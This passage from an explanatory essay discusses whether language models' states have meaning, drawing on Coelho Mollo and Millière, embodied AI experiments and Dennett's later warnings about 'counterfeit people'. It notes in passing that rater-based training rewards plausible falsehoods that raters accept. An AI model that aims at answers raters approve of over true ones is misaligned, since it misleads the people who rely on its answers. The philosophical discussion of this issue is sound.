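But the facts affect this training only through people's judgements. When a rater approves a plausible falsehood, much as the coin detector accepts a slug, training rewards the model just as it would for a truth. The disjunction problem then returns, because the function of the model's states could be to produce true answers or to produce answers that raters will accept.

If the falsehood is an error because the raters meant to reward the truth, the standard comes from the raters' purposes, as the coin detector's standard came from its owners, and the model's content is derived after all. Coelho Mollo and Millière can better explain why it is an error by appealing to what caused the raters' approval. If raters mostly approved answers because the answers were true, truth is part of the causal history of the model's states, whatever the raters intended. This works where raters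 usually know the facts, but on subjects where they are often wrong, training on their approval would give the model a different standard.

In a comment on the philosophers' own summary of their paper, Wojciech Kryszak makes a related objection. People also tune simple control devices until they work well, and he asks how training a language model is different if people judge success in both cases. Another commenter, Wolfgang Stegemann, argues that no causal history could be enough for understanding. A thermometer correlates with temperature but does not understand it, and he thinks more complicated causes change nothing in principle.

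Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that language models understand anything, so the thermometer example is not a direct objection to them. Stegemann also says that causal relations cannot capture intentionality. If so, natural selection cannot explain the intentionality of human thoughts either. Like Searle's, his objection therefore applies to the whole attempt to explain content by causes and history, not just to language models. Kryszak's objection is more specific, because animals succeed or fail without anybody judging them.

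Some artificial systems learn from success that does not depend on a person's opinion of each action. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2020 experiment by Hill and colleagues with an agent in a virtual three-dimensional space. When the agent looked at an unfamiliar object, it received a sentence naming the object, such as "This is a dax". Later it had to carry out instructions like "pick up a dax", and its reward depended on whether it did so, not on whether somebody liked a sentence it produced.

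However, adding a body to a language model is not enough. In the SayCan project, a language model divided requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to perform. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the robot's contact with apples gave the model's states no new content. A model that takes in images can also lack the right training history. Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast these cases with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what they perceive with what they do.

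A robot of this kind is much closer to the one in Dennett's story. Dennett treated his robot as a single agent, but many AI systems now combine a language model with a memory, search tools and other programs, and Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which of these has the content. If a system learns through its actions but the language model inside it never changes, the whole system, rather than the model, may have acquired new meanings.

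### Dennett's later remarks about AI

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for cases in which an organism or machine does something sophisticated without understanding why, as when a cuckoo chick pushes other eggs out of the nest. He also thought that natural selection, which comprehends nothing, could produce minds that do. So he could say that a machine lacks comprehension without giving up his comparison between humans and machines, which is about where meanings come from, not how much a system understands.

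He was much more hostile in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic. Dennett warned that AI now let anybody make digital "people" who could pass for real ones. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him as calling them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He wanted creating them to be illegal. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of citizens, and that counterfeit people would distract and confuse citizens and exploit their fears, to the benefit of those who already have the most power.

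Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist and notes how scathing it is about the "AI community", many of whose members admired Dennett. In the 1980s, Dennett had counted nearly everyone in artificial intelligence as an ally against Searle. He had not changed sides in that dispute, because his complaint in the essay is about deception and power, and it would apply even if every word a chatbot produced had real meaning.

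*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* finds a different tension in Dennett's views. He had long argued against the idea of philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are just like conscious people in every observable way but are not conscious. He thought that if nobody could tell the two apart, either both were conscious or neither was. It therefore seems odd for him to call a machine counterfeit because it can pass for a person.

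Dennett can answer that passing for a person in conversation is a much weaker condition than being indistinguishable from one in every observable way. The coin detector accepts slugs of kind K, but anyone who examines them can see that they are not quarters. Elsewhere he allowed that agency is a matter of degree, and that treating AI systems as agents can both help people predict them and make people easier to fool. A chatbot can therefore lead someone to adopt the intentional stance and expect a friend's loyalty or a witness's knowledge, which the chatbot may not have.

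Still, Dennett's essay makes better sense in light of his earlier argument if a "counterfeit person" is a machine that people pass off as human, whatever kind of mind it has. He had said that people are artefacts too and that our meanings also come from elsewhere, so neither feature can be enough to make something counterfeit. A perfect copy of a banknote is counterfeit simply because the wrong person printed it, but applying this standard to people would imply that history alone can separate a person from an exact imitation, which conflicts with what Dennett said about zombies.
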